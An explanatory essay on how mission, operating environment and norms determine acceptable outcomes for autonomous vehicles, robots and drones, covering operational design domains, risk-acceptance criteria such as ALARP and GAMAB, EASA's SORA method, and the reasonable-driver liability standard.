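# How application context sets acceptable outcomes for autonomous systems

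## What an application context is and why it changes what is acceptable

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human direction at the time. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones and some surveillance software. The people who approve these systems and the people who live alongside them have to decide which outcomes to allow. Their answer depends heavily on where and how a system is used, because an action that is right in one setting can injure somebody in another.

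For example, a warehouse robot that cannot tell what is ahead is right to stop. The firm controls who walks the floor and how fast the other machines travel, so a stationary robot delays work by a few minutes. A driverless car that stops for the same reason in a motorway lane endangers its passengers and everyone coming up behind. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, write that a stop in a motorway lane does not usually count as safe, because the traffic moves so much faster than the stationary car. They rate the same stop on an urban or rural road as less critical. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, attribute the problem to an assumption behind the stop-when-unsure rule that the surroundings can adapt to a stopped vehicle. That assumption mostly holds in warehouses but not on motorways.

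These can be described as two different behaviours, and nobody ever approved of "stop in a lane of fast traffic". A developer who writes the rule that way has made the setting part of the rule, and must know beforehand which facts about the setting to include.

### Mission, operating environment and norms

The *application context* of a deployment is its mission, operating environment and norms. The *mission* is what the system is meant to achieve, and for whom. The *operating environment* consists of the physical surroundings, people and other systems among which the system acts. A *norm* is a social, legal, ethical or regulatory rule that permits, requires or forbids an action in a given situation.

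The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis similarly separates norms from physical limits in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). A concrete barrier stops every car, while a red light stops only the drivers who obey it, and the law penalizes the rest. So a system will always be able to do things it is not permitted to do, and even a full description of its abilities doesn't determine which ones it should use.

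Changing one element at a time shows how much each matters.

Take the mission first. A car signals another vehicle to pull over and blocks its way until it does. If the first car is a police car on patrol, this is its job. If it is a taxi, the passenger should be alarmed. The street and the traffic code are the same in both cases. (Sifakis lists the power to stop vehicles under an agent's means, not its mission, but a police car holds that power because of the work it does.)

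The operating environment can also make a normally acceptable action unacceptable. After a collision, moving to the side of the road is ordinarily sensible because it clears the lane, but not when a person is under the vehicle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a case in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

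Norms can determine whether a car may break the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that German law at the time did not allow this, on the argument that nobody may endanger one person to save another. Under a law that accepted the emergency as a justification, the same drive on the same road would be permissible.

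Real deployments tend to differ in all three elements at once. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) imagine the same model of humanoid robot working in a retirement home and in a factory. The hardware may be identical, but the hazards and the measures needed against them differ. For example, a grip suited to a steel part is unsuitable for helping a frail person out of a chair.

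### What a system does and what others will allow

Performance is what a system does, such as how often it brakes in time, how many parcels it delivers, or how many faces it matches to the wrong name. An outcome is acceptable if those entitled to judge the deployment will allow it, including its errors and side effects. An engineer can run enough trials to measure the rate of wrong matches, but she can't use them to determine how many a town should tolerate.

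A driverless car can avoid collisions and still do harm. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent fourteen to hospital, a driverless car reportedly stalled in the road and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. The car hit nobody, so a count of collisions would miss this failure. Tandon and colleagues collect this case with similar ones, including an evening in 2023 when about ten robotaxis stopped together in a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. Their cases come from news reports and public records of things that went wrong, so they don't show how often a cautious stop does harm.

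Whether a behavior is acceptable also depends on the reason for it. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong value for the speed limit with one that speeds because briefly accelerating is the best way to avoid a crash. A radar gun could record the same speed for both, but most people would want the first car repaired and might well excuse the second.

Safety engineers tend to leave it to others to decide what level of safety is acceptable. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) build their whole procedure to support the claim that a system is "sufficiently safe", but assume that others will define the term. They say this is difficult because people may tolerate less risk (or more) from an autonomous system than from an equivalent human-operated one, which makes direct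 comparison unreliable. Autonomy also brings new risks that somebody has to weigh against its benefits, and it raises ethical questions that a hazard analysis cannot answer. McDermid and colleagues address these matters through a separate process for social acceptability, organised around benefits, harms, human autonomy and fairness, and use its results to help determine what counts as acceptably safe.

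This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves open whether anyone should accept a system that has passed every engineering check.

### The gap that a human operator used to fill

For most of the history of machines, nobody had to fully define acceptable outcomes in advance, because a person was there. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety analysts of traditional systems trust a human to oversee the operation and react safely to unexpected events. The written requirements could therefore be incomplete. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a driver who sets out from York for London with an incompletely defined goal and fills in the details on the way.

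Traffic rules leave much to the driver's interpretation. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) cites Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, under which a driver who overtakes should return to the left promptly but without cutting in. The rule specifies neither a distance nor a time. Under another rule, drivers should not pull out if that would make someone else slow down, so whether a driver has complied depends partly on what the other driver does. Human learners spend much of their training on such special cases, and much of the driving test checks that they interpret the rules as everyone else does. A driving licence therefore certifies an ability to interpret the rules, which a programmer cannot give a vehicle just by copying out the Highway Code.

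People also know when to set aside a written rule. They briefly cross to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash, and they drive through a red light when a police officer waves them on.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the *semantic gap* as the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what its specification states. The paper identifies three causes. First, the environment is too complex and changeable to describe completely. Second, the system is complex and may change as it learns. Third, designers keep transferring decisions from people to the machine, including some that had required human interpretation, ethical judgement and lawful behaviour.

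Burton and colleagues doubt that machine learning closes the gap, even though a system can learn from examples what nobody managed to write down. They describe a vision system that might rate an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian and in the next frame, which looks the same to a person, as 26% likely to be a human and 67% likely to be a road sign. The developer no longer has to write out the intended behaviour but must now show that the learned behaviour matches it, which may be just as hard.

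Human judgement is fallible, and Kröger and Brettin note the paradox of relying on a person to rescue a technology meant to remove human error from driving. But when a system no longer has a person to exercise judgement, its designers must build that judgement in beforehand or do without it.

### Stating the conditions in advance

Without a person who can handle any situation, developers can limit the situations an autonomous system faces. McDermid and colleagues recount that London's Docklands Light Railway has long run trains autonomously, with a good safety record, because its builders physically kept people off the tracks and used signals to control the traffic. A developer can't fence off a city street in this way, but can state the conditions under which the system will operate and keep it out of all others.

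For road vehicles, this statement is called the *operational design domain*, or ODD. It sets out the conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, for which the developer designed the system. The definition that Kröger and Brettin take from European Union rules covers environmental and geographical limits, time of day, and the presence of particular traffic or road features. Burton and colleagues explain that, typically, a car may drive itself only on certain stretches of motorway, in a limited range of weather and without overtaking, while a driverless urban service keeps to an area for which its maker holds very detailed maps. Each limit makes the system easier to assess but less useful.

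Osborne and Hawkins, of the University of York, find the ODD insufficient, mainly because people do not agree on what it is. They list six published definitions. In one, the ODD is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to function. In another, it is everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, and in a third, it is a subset of the situations a human driver could deal with. These definitions can conflict: if fog is common along a route and the car's cameras cannot cope with it, the fog is inside the ODD on the second definition but outside it on the first. Writers also disagree about whether the ODD should include limits on the vehicle's own behaviour, which Osborne and Hawkins think belong in the safety requirements. An analyst who receives an ODD from another company therefore cannot be sure what it describes, and Osborne and Hawkins see no way to trust it as proof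 of safety.

Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Osborne and Hawkins accept one existing definition of the operational design domain (ODD), the environment for which a system is designed and in which it can operate safely. A regulator that imposed a single definition would answer much of their objection. The SACE guidance, which both men helped to write, treats the ODD as the motor industry's name for their own preferred model. More fundamentally, they argue that existing methods describe the environment, the system's abilities and its tasks separately, although hazards come from the combination.

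### The context of safe operation

Their replacement is the *context of safe operation*, which has three connected parts. The *operational domain model* describes the things the system may have to interact with safely while it works, as well as its operating hours and any forbidden zones. The *autonomous capabilities* are the functions the system can carry out on its own. The *operating scenarios* are the actions and events it may go through on the way to its objective.

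Osborne and Hawkins give the example of a driverless shuttle that carries passengers between an airport terminal and the car parks. To work out what happens if the front lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) fails, an analyst needs more than the sensor's specification. She needs to know what the shuttle is going to do, what it will meet, such as other vehicles, people, road infrastructure and weather, and which scenarios follow, such as a junction with oncoming traffic or a pedestrian crossing. A fault that matters little while the shuttle stands at the terminal may matter a great deal as it nears the crossing. She must also ask how the answer changes if heavy rain starts halfway through the trip. A change to one of these factors also affects the others. For example, leaving a feature out of the domain model can change the scenarios that the shuttle has to handle.

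A description of an application context needs enough detail to reveal interactions that could hurt someone, but not so much that the analyst has to work through combinations that make no difference to safety. Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting with a rough description and adding detail only when the safety analysis shows a need for it. They tried this on a robot that delivers small packages around an office. They identified a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container as hard to detect, and laboratory tests then showed that no single sensor could find all three in every kind of lighting. The team therefore added lighting and sensor health to the list of things to monitor, and could name the combinations of the two that put the robot outside its domain. Some of these combinations call for a reduced domain with tighter limits, and others for an immediate move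 to a safe state. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, where an entry for "people" is too coarse because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

Osborne and Hawkins concede that they have demonstrated their method in only one application, an office robot, and that it has not yet been integrated with ordinary safety engineering. A single application is thin evidence for a general method. The method also covers less than an application context does. It represents mission and environment well but gives norms only a minor place. The office robot was barred from stairways and toilets, for example, but Osborne and Hawkins class such prohibitions as restrictions imposed by the customer, separate from safety requirements. A robot could stay within its context of safe operation and still behave in ways that the office staff found intolerable.

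### Why approval does not travel

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. A reviewer or regulator can use it to decide whether to permit a deployment. If the application or the environment changes, engineers have to make the argument again.

The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that organises discussion of computing research, reached the same position after consulting a wider group. At its workshops in October 2019 and February 2020, people from universities, industry and government discussed how to gain justified confidence in autonomous systems, which engineers call assurance. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports as one of the main findings from the series that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all". An argument for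 safety is useful only in the context its makers intended. That context includes the physical surroundings, the assumptions in the reasoning, and the faults and attacks the makers considered. They should therefore state what the argument does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to a change in context.

Because open environments change, sometimes abruptly, and systems that learn change too, Topcu and colleagues also want developers to verify a design provisionally and keep checking its assumptions after deployment. They add that the level of assurance people find acceptable will change as the public comes to understand the benefits and risks. A system could become acceptable or unacceptable without any change in its performance. These are the conclusions of invited specialists, not experimental results, though the robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it is the sort of event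 they had in mind when they warned about assumptions.

### Four views and three disputes

There are four competing views on what makes an outcome acceptable in a given context. On the risk-limit view, the risk that remains after all safety measures must be below a limit set for that context. On the careful-human view, the system must do what a careful and competent person would do in the same role. On the norm-keeping view, the system must respect the social, legal and ethical rules of the place where it works. On the authority view, an accountable person or body decides what the mission justifies and answers for the result.

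The four agree on easy cases, and none of them defends a car that stops in the fast lane for no reason. They disagree about whether a good total is enough, for example when driverless cars reduce crashes overall but shift some of the harm onto people who were safer before. They also disagree about who decides which errors are tolerable in a system that will sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss what it should catch. Finally, they disagree about whether anyone can specify a context in advance, since every approval describes a setting as it was when the approval was written.

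## The view that acceptable means risk below a limit set for the setting

Safety engineers usually judge a system by how much harm it is likely to do. They estimate the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains after all safety measures, and recommend approval if it meets the *acceptance criterion*, a limit set in advance. They do not have to show that the system will never hurt anyone.

On this view, the setting matters because it changes the numbers. The engineer can apply the same theory and risk calculation to the stopped warehouse robot and the car stopped on a motorway, but the calculated risk is much higher for the car.

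### Estimating the harm

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. For driverless vehicles, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, add how often the vehicle meets the situation in which the harm could happen. They multiply the three quantities for each scenario and add up the results over the whole operational design domain:

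Risk = Σ (exposure × probability of harm × severity)

*Exposure* is how often the system meets the scenario, for example per hour of driving. *Probability of harm* is the chance that the scenario ends in a crash. *Severity* is how bad the crash is for the people in it. If only deaths count, severity is the average number of deaths per crash.

Suppose a driverless shuttle meets a child running out from behind a parked car once in 1,000 hours, hits the child in one of every 10,000 such encounters, and one in ten of those collisions is fatal. This scenario contributes 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.1 deaths per hour, or one death per 100 million hours. If the operator moves the shuttle to a route past a primary school, exposure to this scenario might rise tenfold, although the vehicle is the same. If the operator raises its speed, collisions become more likely because the shuttle has less time to brake,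 and a larger share of them are fatal because it hits harder.

Op den Camp and de Gelder would estimate exposure from recordings of many kilometres of ordinary driving, and the other two factors from computer simulations of each scenario. They favour a risk figure partly because road authorities want a result they can explain to politicians and the public. If the estimate is sound, a town council can learn more from an expected number of deaths per year than from the fact that a shuttle passed 14,000 tests.

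### Four rationales for a limit

The formula doesn't determine how much risk is too much. The motor industry's main guidance on this is ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four rationales that the standard offers manufacturers for accepting residual risk, though the standard permits others.

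Under *ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the developer must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the value of the harm it would prevent. In symbols, the developer may leave out a measure only if C > d × B, where C is the measure's cost, B is the value of the harm it would prevent, and d is a factor above 1 that favours safety. The developer shows that it has met this test by studying the measures it has not yet taken. ALARP alone sets no fixed risk limit, so regulators often combine it with a maximum risk that the developer may not exceed, however much money doing so would save.

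*GAMAB*, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to carry no more risk than similar systems already in service: R(new) ≤ R(existing). Some engineers call it GAME, which replaces "as good" with "equivalent". *Positive risk balance* compares a new system with what it replaces. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, a driverless car must cause less injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver: R(new) < R(human).

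*MEM*, or minimum endogenous mortality, limits the risk to each individual. Everyone has some background risk of death from the technology around them, and this risk is lowest among older children. A new system may add only a small fraction of that minimum to a person's risk. If the minimum is two deaths per 10,000 people a year and regulators let any one system add a twentieth of that, the limit for each system is one death per 100,000 people a year.

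The same machine can be acceptable under one of these rationales and unacceptable under another. In a hypothetical town, human-driven minibuses injure four people per 10 million kilometres, and an established fleet of driverless shuttles injures one. A second company offers shuttles that would injure two. They pass on positive risk balance because they would injure half as many people as the minibuses, but they fail on GAMAB if the comparison is with the established shuttles. In a town with only minibuses, they would pass both tests. Even there, they could fail on ALARP if the company left out a cheap extra sensor that would halve the injuries.

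I don't think any of these verdicts is a miscalculation. GAMAB gets stricter as the technology improves, which protects the public from cheap new systems that are less safe than existing ones, but may also keep out useful ones. Positive risk balance allows more systems into use early, but it can hide harm shifting from one group to another.

ISO 21448 includes a worked example that derives a numerical limit from a rationale. Automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes without cause, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. In the example, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, since the system exists to prevent those collisions. The engineer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions that year, A, to get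 the average distance between collisions, B = M/A. With invented figures of 500 billion kilometres and 100,000 collisions, B is 5 million kilometres. To be cautious, the engineer uses the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, and may add a safety factor.

### Limits in different settings

Drone regulators publish numerical limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains targets for drone flights that need individual authorisation. For driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk by comparison with human driving.

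| Setting | Test | Whose safety counts |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, risk on the ground | Fewer than one death per million flight hours | People not involved in the flight |
| Drone, mostly uncontrolled airspace | Fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours | Aircraft not involved in the flight |
| Drone, mostly controlled airspace | One mid-air collision per billion flight hours | Aircraft not involved in the flight |
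| Fully automated vehicle in the EU | Overall risk no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | Occupants and other road users |

To compare road and air risk, an analyst has to convert miles into hours. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, human drivers take about 3.3 million hours to cover 100 million miles. One death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the order of the American rate, is therefore about 0.3 deaths per million hours. EASA's ground target for drones is about three times as high, and it excludes anyone who agreed to take part in the flight, whereas the road figure includes drivers and passengers.

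Total harm also depends on how many hours people drive or fly, and cars are on the road for far more hours than drones are in the air, so EASA's targets don't necessarily mean it is careless. EASA says it set them so that drones would pose no greater risk to third parties than manned aviation does, which is GAMAB reasoning applied to aircraft.

The choice of unit also affects which systems pass. Suppose a shuttle travels at 10 miles per hour and matches the human rate of 0.3 deaths per million hours. Because it covers a third of the distance that human drivers cover in an hour, it kills three times as many people per mile. A passenger crossing town should care about the rate per mile, while a resident living beside the route may care more about the risk per year.

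An hourly limit alone doesn't protect that resident. Suppose an operator flies drones over the same hamlet for 2,000 hours a year, exactly at EASA's ground target, so the expected toll is 0.002 deaths a year. If 20 residents share all of that risk equally, each faces a one in 10,000 chance of death every year, ten times the MEM limit in the example above.

Some safety engineers reject a single risk limit even for one type of vehicle. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the engineering firm and its partners wrote for the UK Department for Transport, recommends that manufacturers argue the safety of low-speed automated vehicles case by case. Manufacturers may use ALARP, GAMAB or positive risk balance, or compare the vehicle with an average driver or a competent and careful one. HORIBA MIRA also wants approvals to specify routes, so a developer that had tested only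 in Greenwich and Coventry could not use those tests alone to justify deployment in Milton Keynes.

### One drone over three kinds of ground

The drone rules show most clearly how one risk limit can lead to different requirements. EASA's method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), is now in version 2.5 and covers both drones flown by a remote pilot and highly automated ones whose pilot cannot intervene.

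Most of the difference between settings comes from the number of people under the drone. EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* (2023), a consultation draft, uses the term *critical area* for the patch of ground where a crashing drone would hit a standing person. If the critical area is 10 square metres, everybody is outdoors and every hit is fatal, then one crash in 20,000 kills someone over sparsely populated land with five people per square kilometre. The rate rises to one in 20 over a suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and to one in two over a crowd with 50,000. To stay within one death per million flight hours, the drone may lose control once in 50 hours over the sparsely populated land, once in 50,000 hours over the suburb, and once in 500,000 hours over the crowd.

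SORA replaces this arithmetic with tables. A drone one metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second can illustrate the relevant steps.

The operator first describes the flight and finds the highest population density in the area at risk, including a buffer around the planned route. The aircraft's size and speed and this density determine the *ground risk class*, from 1 to 10. The operator may then lower the class by taking precautions, but this explanation assumes none for now.

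The next factor is the risk of hitting another aircraft, which EASA grades from *a* (almost no manned aircraft) to *d*. This example assumes class *b*, where encounters are unlikely but possible. Ground and air risk together determine the *specific assurance and integrity level*, or SAIL, from I to VI. The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which range from crew training to protection against bad weather. The operator's own declaration is usually enough for a low requirement, but the authority or a body it designates checks the evidence for a high one.

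| Ground below | People per km² | Ground risk class | SAIL | Safety objectives | Evidence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote land | Under 5 | 2 | II | 10 low, 1 medium, 6 with nothing to show | The authority may accept the designer's declaration |
| Suburb | Under 5,000 | 5 | IV | 13 medium, 4 high | Design verification report from EASA |
| Crowd | Over 50,000 | 7 | VI | All 17 high | Type certificate from EASA |

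The air risk over a town may well be higher than over a forest, but class *c* would not change the SAIL for the suburb or the crowd, because the ground risk already puts the suburb at IV and the crowd at VI.

Precautions can change the result. Most people in a suburb are indoors much of the time, and a small drone is unlikely to come through a roof. If the operator can show this, the suburban flight drops to ground risk class 4 and SAIL III. The operator gets no such credit for the flight over the crowd, which has no shelter. A very reliable parachute could still reduce that flight's ground risk class by two points, to class 5 and SAIL IV.

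A larger drone faces stricter requirements over populated areas. For a drone three metres across flying at up to 35 metres per second, the classes are 3 over remote land, 6 over the suburb and 8 over the crowd. Remote land still gives SAIL II, but the suburb gives SAIL V, and the flight over the crowd falls outside SORA and under the stricter rules for certified aircraft. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* also explicitly excludes flights over assemblies of people by drones of three metres or more.

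SORA also covers places the drone is not supposed to go. For the one-metre drone, the operator has to assess the area extending at least five kilometres beyond the planned one, in case the drone flies off. If the remote land lies within a kilometre of a festival with 100,000 visitors, the flight stays at SAIL II, but the operator needs a medium-strength system for keeping the drone inside its area instead of a low-strength one.

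These categories work only as well as they fit local conditions. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, found that version 2.0, with just three population bands, lacked the detail needed for the country's almost empty areas. Version 2.5 has seven bands, but with finer bands a flight's risk level can depend on the size of the map cells. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* describes a single house with five residents in a map cell 200 metres square. The cell's density is 125 people per square kilometre, although EASA's verbal description of the area would put it below 50. For the one-metre drone, that moves the flight from SAIL II to SAIL III. With 400-metre cells, the same house gives 31 people per square kilometre and the flight stays at SAIL II. EASA lets operators submit better local data, which helps, but someone still has to choose the cell size.

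### Estimating events that almost never happen

A limit is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it, and the lower the limit, the harder that becomes. Suppose that failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, which is the assumption in the ISO 21448 braking example. If the criterion allows one failure per distance L, a test with no failures must cover about 3L before the engineer can be 95% confident that the system meets it. (The chance of driving 3L without a failure at exactly the permitted rate is e⁻³, or about 5%.)

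For the emergency brake above, that means 15 million kilometres without an unjustified stop. A developer would need 300 million miles without a death to show directly that a car kills no more than one person per 100 million miles. A drone operator would need three million flight hours. A significant software update could make much of that evidence obsolete, because the failure rate may have changed.

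Betschinske and colleagues accept that this method becomes infeasible at higher levels of automation. They reviewed ways to reduce test driving and found that all had gaps in their reasoning or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The car-parts firm Continental funded the work and two of its employees co-wrote the paper, so the team had good reason to welcome a method that required less driving.

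Defenders of risk limits reply that engineers can estimate a death rate without waiting for deaths, by studying the more common events that lead up to them. HORIBA MIRA suggests recording every failure that happened to be harmless, such as when a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who then doesn't step into the road. Such failures are far more frequent than collisions, so a test programme finds them sooner. The scenario formula works in a similar way, since exposure, crash probability and severity are each easier to estimate than the death rate.

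This is a good reply for hazards that someone has identified. But Op den Camp and de Gelder concede that the number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite, and that engineers still find it hard to show that their simulations match reality. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. ISO 21448 therefore also requires manufacturers to look for unknown scenarios and to monitor vehicles after release, partly to check the original risk estimate. Monitoring can correct a bad estimate, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

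SORA avoids much of the problem because it doesn't ask the operator to measure a death rate. The operator has to show good maintenance, a trained crew, a sound design and so on, and SORA specifies which combination is judged enough to keep the flight within the target. This works better for drones than it would for cars. A drone that loses control mostly just falls, and its operator can estimate who is underneath. A car causes harm through its interactions with other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who react to it.

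### Choosing the benchmark

Critics also object that the limit presents a value judgement as a measurement, as in the emergency-braking example. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the benchmark is strict because most unjustified stops do not cause a collision. It is also lenient, because it credits the system with preventing every rear-end collision, which no such system can do. An engineer could defend a stricter or more lenient figure without making an arithmetic error.

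The choice matters more when the company making it benefits from it. Commenting on the draft EU regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that manufacturers could define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. It wanted public authorities to set the required safety levels. This seems right for the final decision, though the manufacturer often knows best what its system can do and would have to supply much of the evidence.

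Even a public benchmark needs a justification, because public tolerance of a risk from one technology is weak evidence that people would accept the same risk from another. EASA describes the risk from manned aviation as socially acceptable and uses it as a benchmark for drones. But people may put up with aircraft noise and the occasional crash because aircraft take them on holiday, and they may not feel the same about a drone delivering a stranger's parcel.

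The best answer is that every way of approving a system involves such choices, and a numerical limit at least makes them visible. A citizen who thinks one death per million flight hours is too many can say so and propose another figure. Arguing with an official who simply finds a system "safe enough" is much harder. HORIBA MIRA acknowledges that engineering evidence can show a vehicle is safe with a certain level of statistical confidence, and that policy-makers must then judge whether that level is high enough.

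### Harms that have no unit

SORA is built around deaths. One reason EASA gives is that they are easy to count, since authorities know what a fatal injury is and almost no fatality goes unreported. The method excludes privacy, security and environmental protection. It also excludes damage to critical infrastructure, partly because countries differ in how seriously they take it.

This view leaves out harms such as loss of privacy. A drone with a camera might film hundreds of gardens on every flight over the suburb, but its ground risk class would be the same with the camera switched off. The operator could count the hours of footage or the number of people in it, but neither figure measures the harm. Ten seconds of film of someone in their bedroom may be worse than a month of film of a car park, and people disagree about how much worse.

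Most defenders of risk limits would do better to keep intrusions on privacy and similar harms separate from the risk calculation, as EASA does. If an engineer gave each intrusion a value and added it to the sum, a sufficiently safe drone could make up for spying on people by crashing less often, which few of those people would accept. Under EU rules, authorities can consider privacy or disruption to a community alongside the safety assessment, and the operator must still obey other applicable laws. Every flight must then meet the risk limit, and the authority needs some other basis for deciding whether the drone may film the gardens.

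## The view that acceptable means doing what a careful human in the same role would do

On the careful-human view, a machine's conduct is acceptable if it matches what a careful and competent person would do in the same job and circumstances. An official deciding whether a drone may film gardens, for example, could start with how people who already work above gardens behave. A careful roofer can see into the neighbours' bedrooms but keeps her eyes on her work, and we can tell that she is behaving well without calculating risks.

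One argument for this view is that the standards already exist. Societies have long had expectations of drivers, nurses and security guards, and they adjust them to the setting. Driving at 30 miles per hour may be blameless on an empty road at noon but is reckless past a school gate at half past eight in the morning.

The other argument concerns the people exposed to the machine. A pedestrian's broken leg is just as serious whether a person or a computer was driving, and she never agreed to let the computer replace the person. *Mind the Gaps: Logical English, Prolog, and Multi-agent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) puts this in legal terms, stating that when a technology replaces a human, people can reasonably expect it to be as safe as a human doing the same task.

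### How the law judges carelessness

In law, *negligence* is roughly a failure to take reasonable care. The classic English definition comes from *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks*, an 1856 case about a water main that burst in an exceptional frost. Under it, a person is negligent if he does something that a "prudent and reasonable man" would not do, or fails to do something that a reasonable man would. The waterworks won because a reasonable company would not have prepared for such a severe frost.

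CALI's *Negligence*, a textbook chapter for American law students, explains that the reasonable person standard is objective. A court considers what an imaginary reasonable person would have done or should have known, not what the defendant thought, so a driver who sincerely believed he had room to overtake can still be negligent. The chapter advises students to look for a precaution that the defendant could have taken but didn't, and then to ask whether leaving it out was reasonable. For a van driver who reversed over a bicycle, the precaution might be a glance in the mirror.

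Because the standard is objective, a court can compare what the car did with what a reasonable driver would have done, even though words like "carelessness" and "inattention" describe states of mind that a car doesn't have.

### The reasonable driver standard

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, turn this idea into a proposal for American law in *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023). They ask legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". This is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true because it is useful, as when it treats a company as a person. The software has no money to pay compensation, so the injured person would claim against the manufacturer.

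Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give an example. A car's owner is asleep in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer invited him to be, when the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing. Under their proposal, a court would reason roughly as follows:

1. The computer was driving, so the court examines the computer's conduct and not the sleeping owner's.
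2. The court imagines an attentive and unimpaired human driver in the same situation.
3. It compares what that person would have done to reduce the risk with what the car did. A human who ran the light without an excuse, such as brake failure, would be negligent simply for breaking the traffic law.
4. The car did worse than the reasonable driver, so the manufacturer is liable.

Koopman and Widen (2023) explain in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* that if an automated car took the precautions of a reasonable driver and crashed anyway, the manufacturer would not be liable for the driving. The manufacturer could also argue that the victim was partly to blame, as a human defendant can.

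For each crash, the court compares the driving with what a reasonable driver, not an average one, would have done. A good record elsewhere is no defence. A person who has driven perfectly for 40 years is still responsible if he gets drunk, runs a red light and hits someone, and Koopman and Widen would treat a fleet that halves road deaths the same way.

A manufacturer might reply that *product liability*, the law on defective goods, already covers faulty software. Koopman and Widen would still allow product liability claims, but they consider a negligence claim cheaper and more efficient for ordinary crashes. They seem right about the red light case, because a witness can say what colour the light was, while proving a defect might take months of expert argument about code.

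Koopman and Widen do not think avoiding negligence is enough, however. Robotaxis could brake so unpredictably that other cars rear-end them twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, yet never be legally at fault. A careful driver also allows for other people's mistakes, such as speeding or entering a junction just after the light turns red. They therefore want safety figures to include every crash, whoever was to blame.

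### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law also compares automated vehicles with good human drivers, but mainly when deciding whether to allow them on the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State for Transport must assess this for the location and circumstances of the intended travel, so a car might pass for motorways in Kent but fail for central Glasgow.

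The Secretary of State must also write a statement of safety principles to guide the assessment. Under section 2 of the Act, the principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act also applies this standard to people who take over from the car. They can lose their protection from prosecution for something the car did if their driving afterwards fell below the standard and contributed to the offence.

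The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026, in its *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control at all times, including during unexpected events;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly;
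6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with emergency services, including by following their instructions;
9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for;
10. take account, in their design, of the territory where they will operate.

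Most of these describe behaviour an examiner could watch for. The Department chose this approach partly because members of the public, in six workshops, described careful driving by what drivers do rather than how often they crash. Britain's driving-test agency has already adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark for automated lane keeping based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

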